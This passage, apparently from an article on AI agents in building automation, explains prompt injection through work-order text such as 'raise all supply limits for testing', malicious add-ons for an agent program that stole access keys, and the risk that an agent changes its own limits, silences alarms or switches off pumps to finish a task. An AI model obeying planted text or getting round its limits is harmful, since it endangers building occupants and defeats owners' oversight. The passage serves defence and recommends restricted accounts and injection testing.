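The drawback is that reading the log creates a new way to mislead the software. Unlike a false sensor reading, which can distort BCOOLER's predictions but can't give it instructions, text can instruct an agent. If a work order contains "raise all supply limits for testing," the agent may treat it as a command, whether a technician wrote it carelessly or an attacker planted it. Security specialists call the deliberate version prompt injection. Neubauer and colleagues found that few designs check where such text comes from, and that the control prototypes had no formal layer of limits between the model and the equipment.

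Add-on tools carry a similar risk. *We tried using AI for real building work* (2026), a building-automation trade article, describes attackers who put malicious code into public add-ons for the agent program OpenClaw and stole access keys. The article warns that the building industry is adopting the same basic architecture.

Wider access also weakens the checks that remain. A limit on water temperature does nothing if the agent can change the limit, silence the alarm or switch off the pump through another tool. The laboratory's filter is designed for an agent that may make errors or read hostile text but is not malicious. A capable agent might look for ways around a restriction simply to finish its task, so designers should not rely on it to respect a limit it has permission to remove.

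A building can also lose its fallback when an agent replaces staff. If an agent that sorts alarms fails, the fallback is the people who used to sort them, but an owner who bought the agent to save labor may have moved them to other work. A setpoint controller is different because the old control sequence is still on site if the controller fails. Google kept its fallback by leaving its old rules in place.

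The old safeguards therefore look sufficient for an agent that can only propose setpoints to an unchanged building management system, in a building where the worst likely result is a few hours of discomfort. An agent that also manages alarms, access rights or its own limits needs additional safeguards. Owners can limit what an agent can change by giving it a separate account that can read widely but write only to a short list of setpoints. Before connecting it, they can plant false instructions in test work orders and check whether it acts on them.
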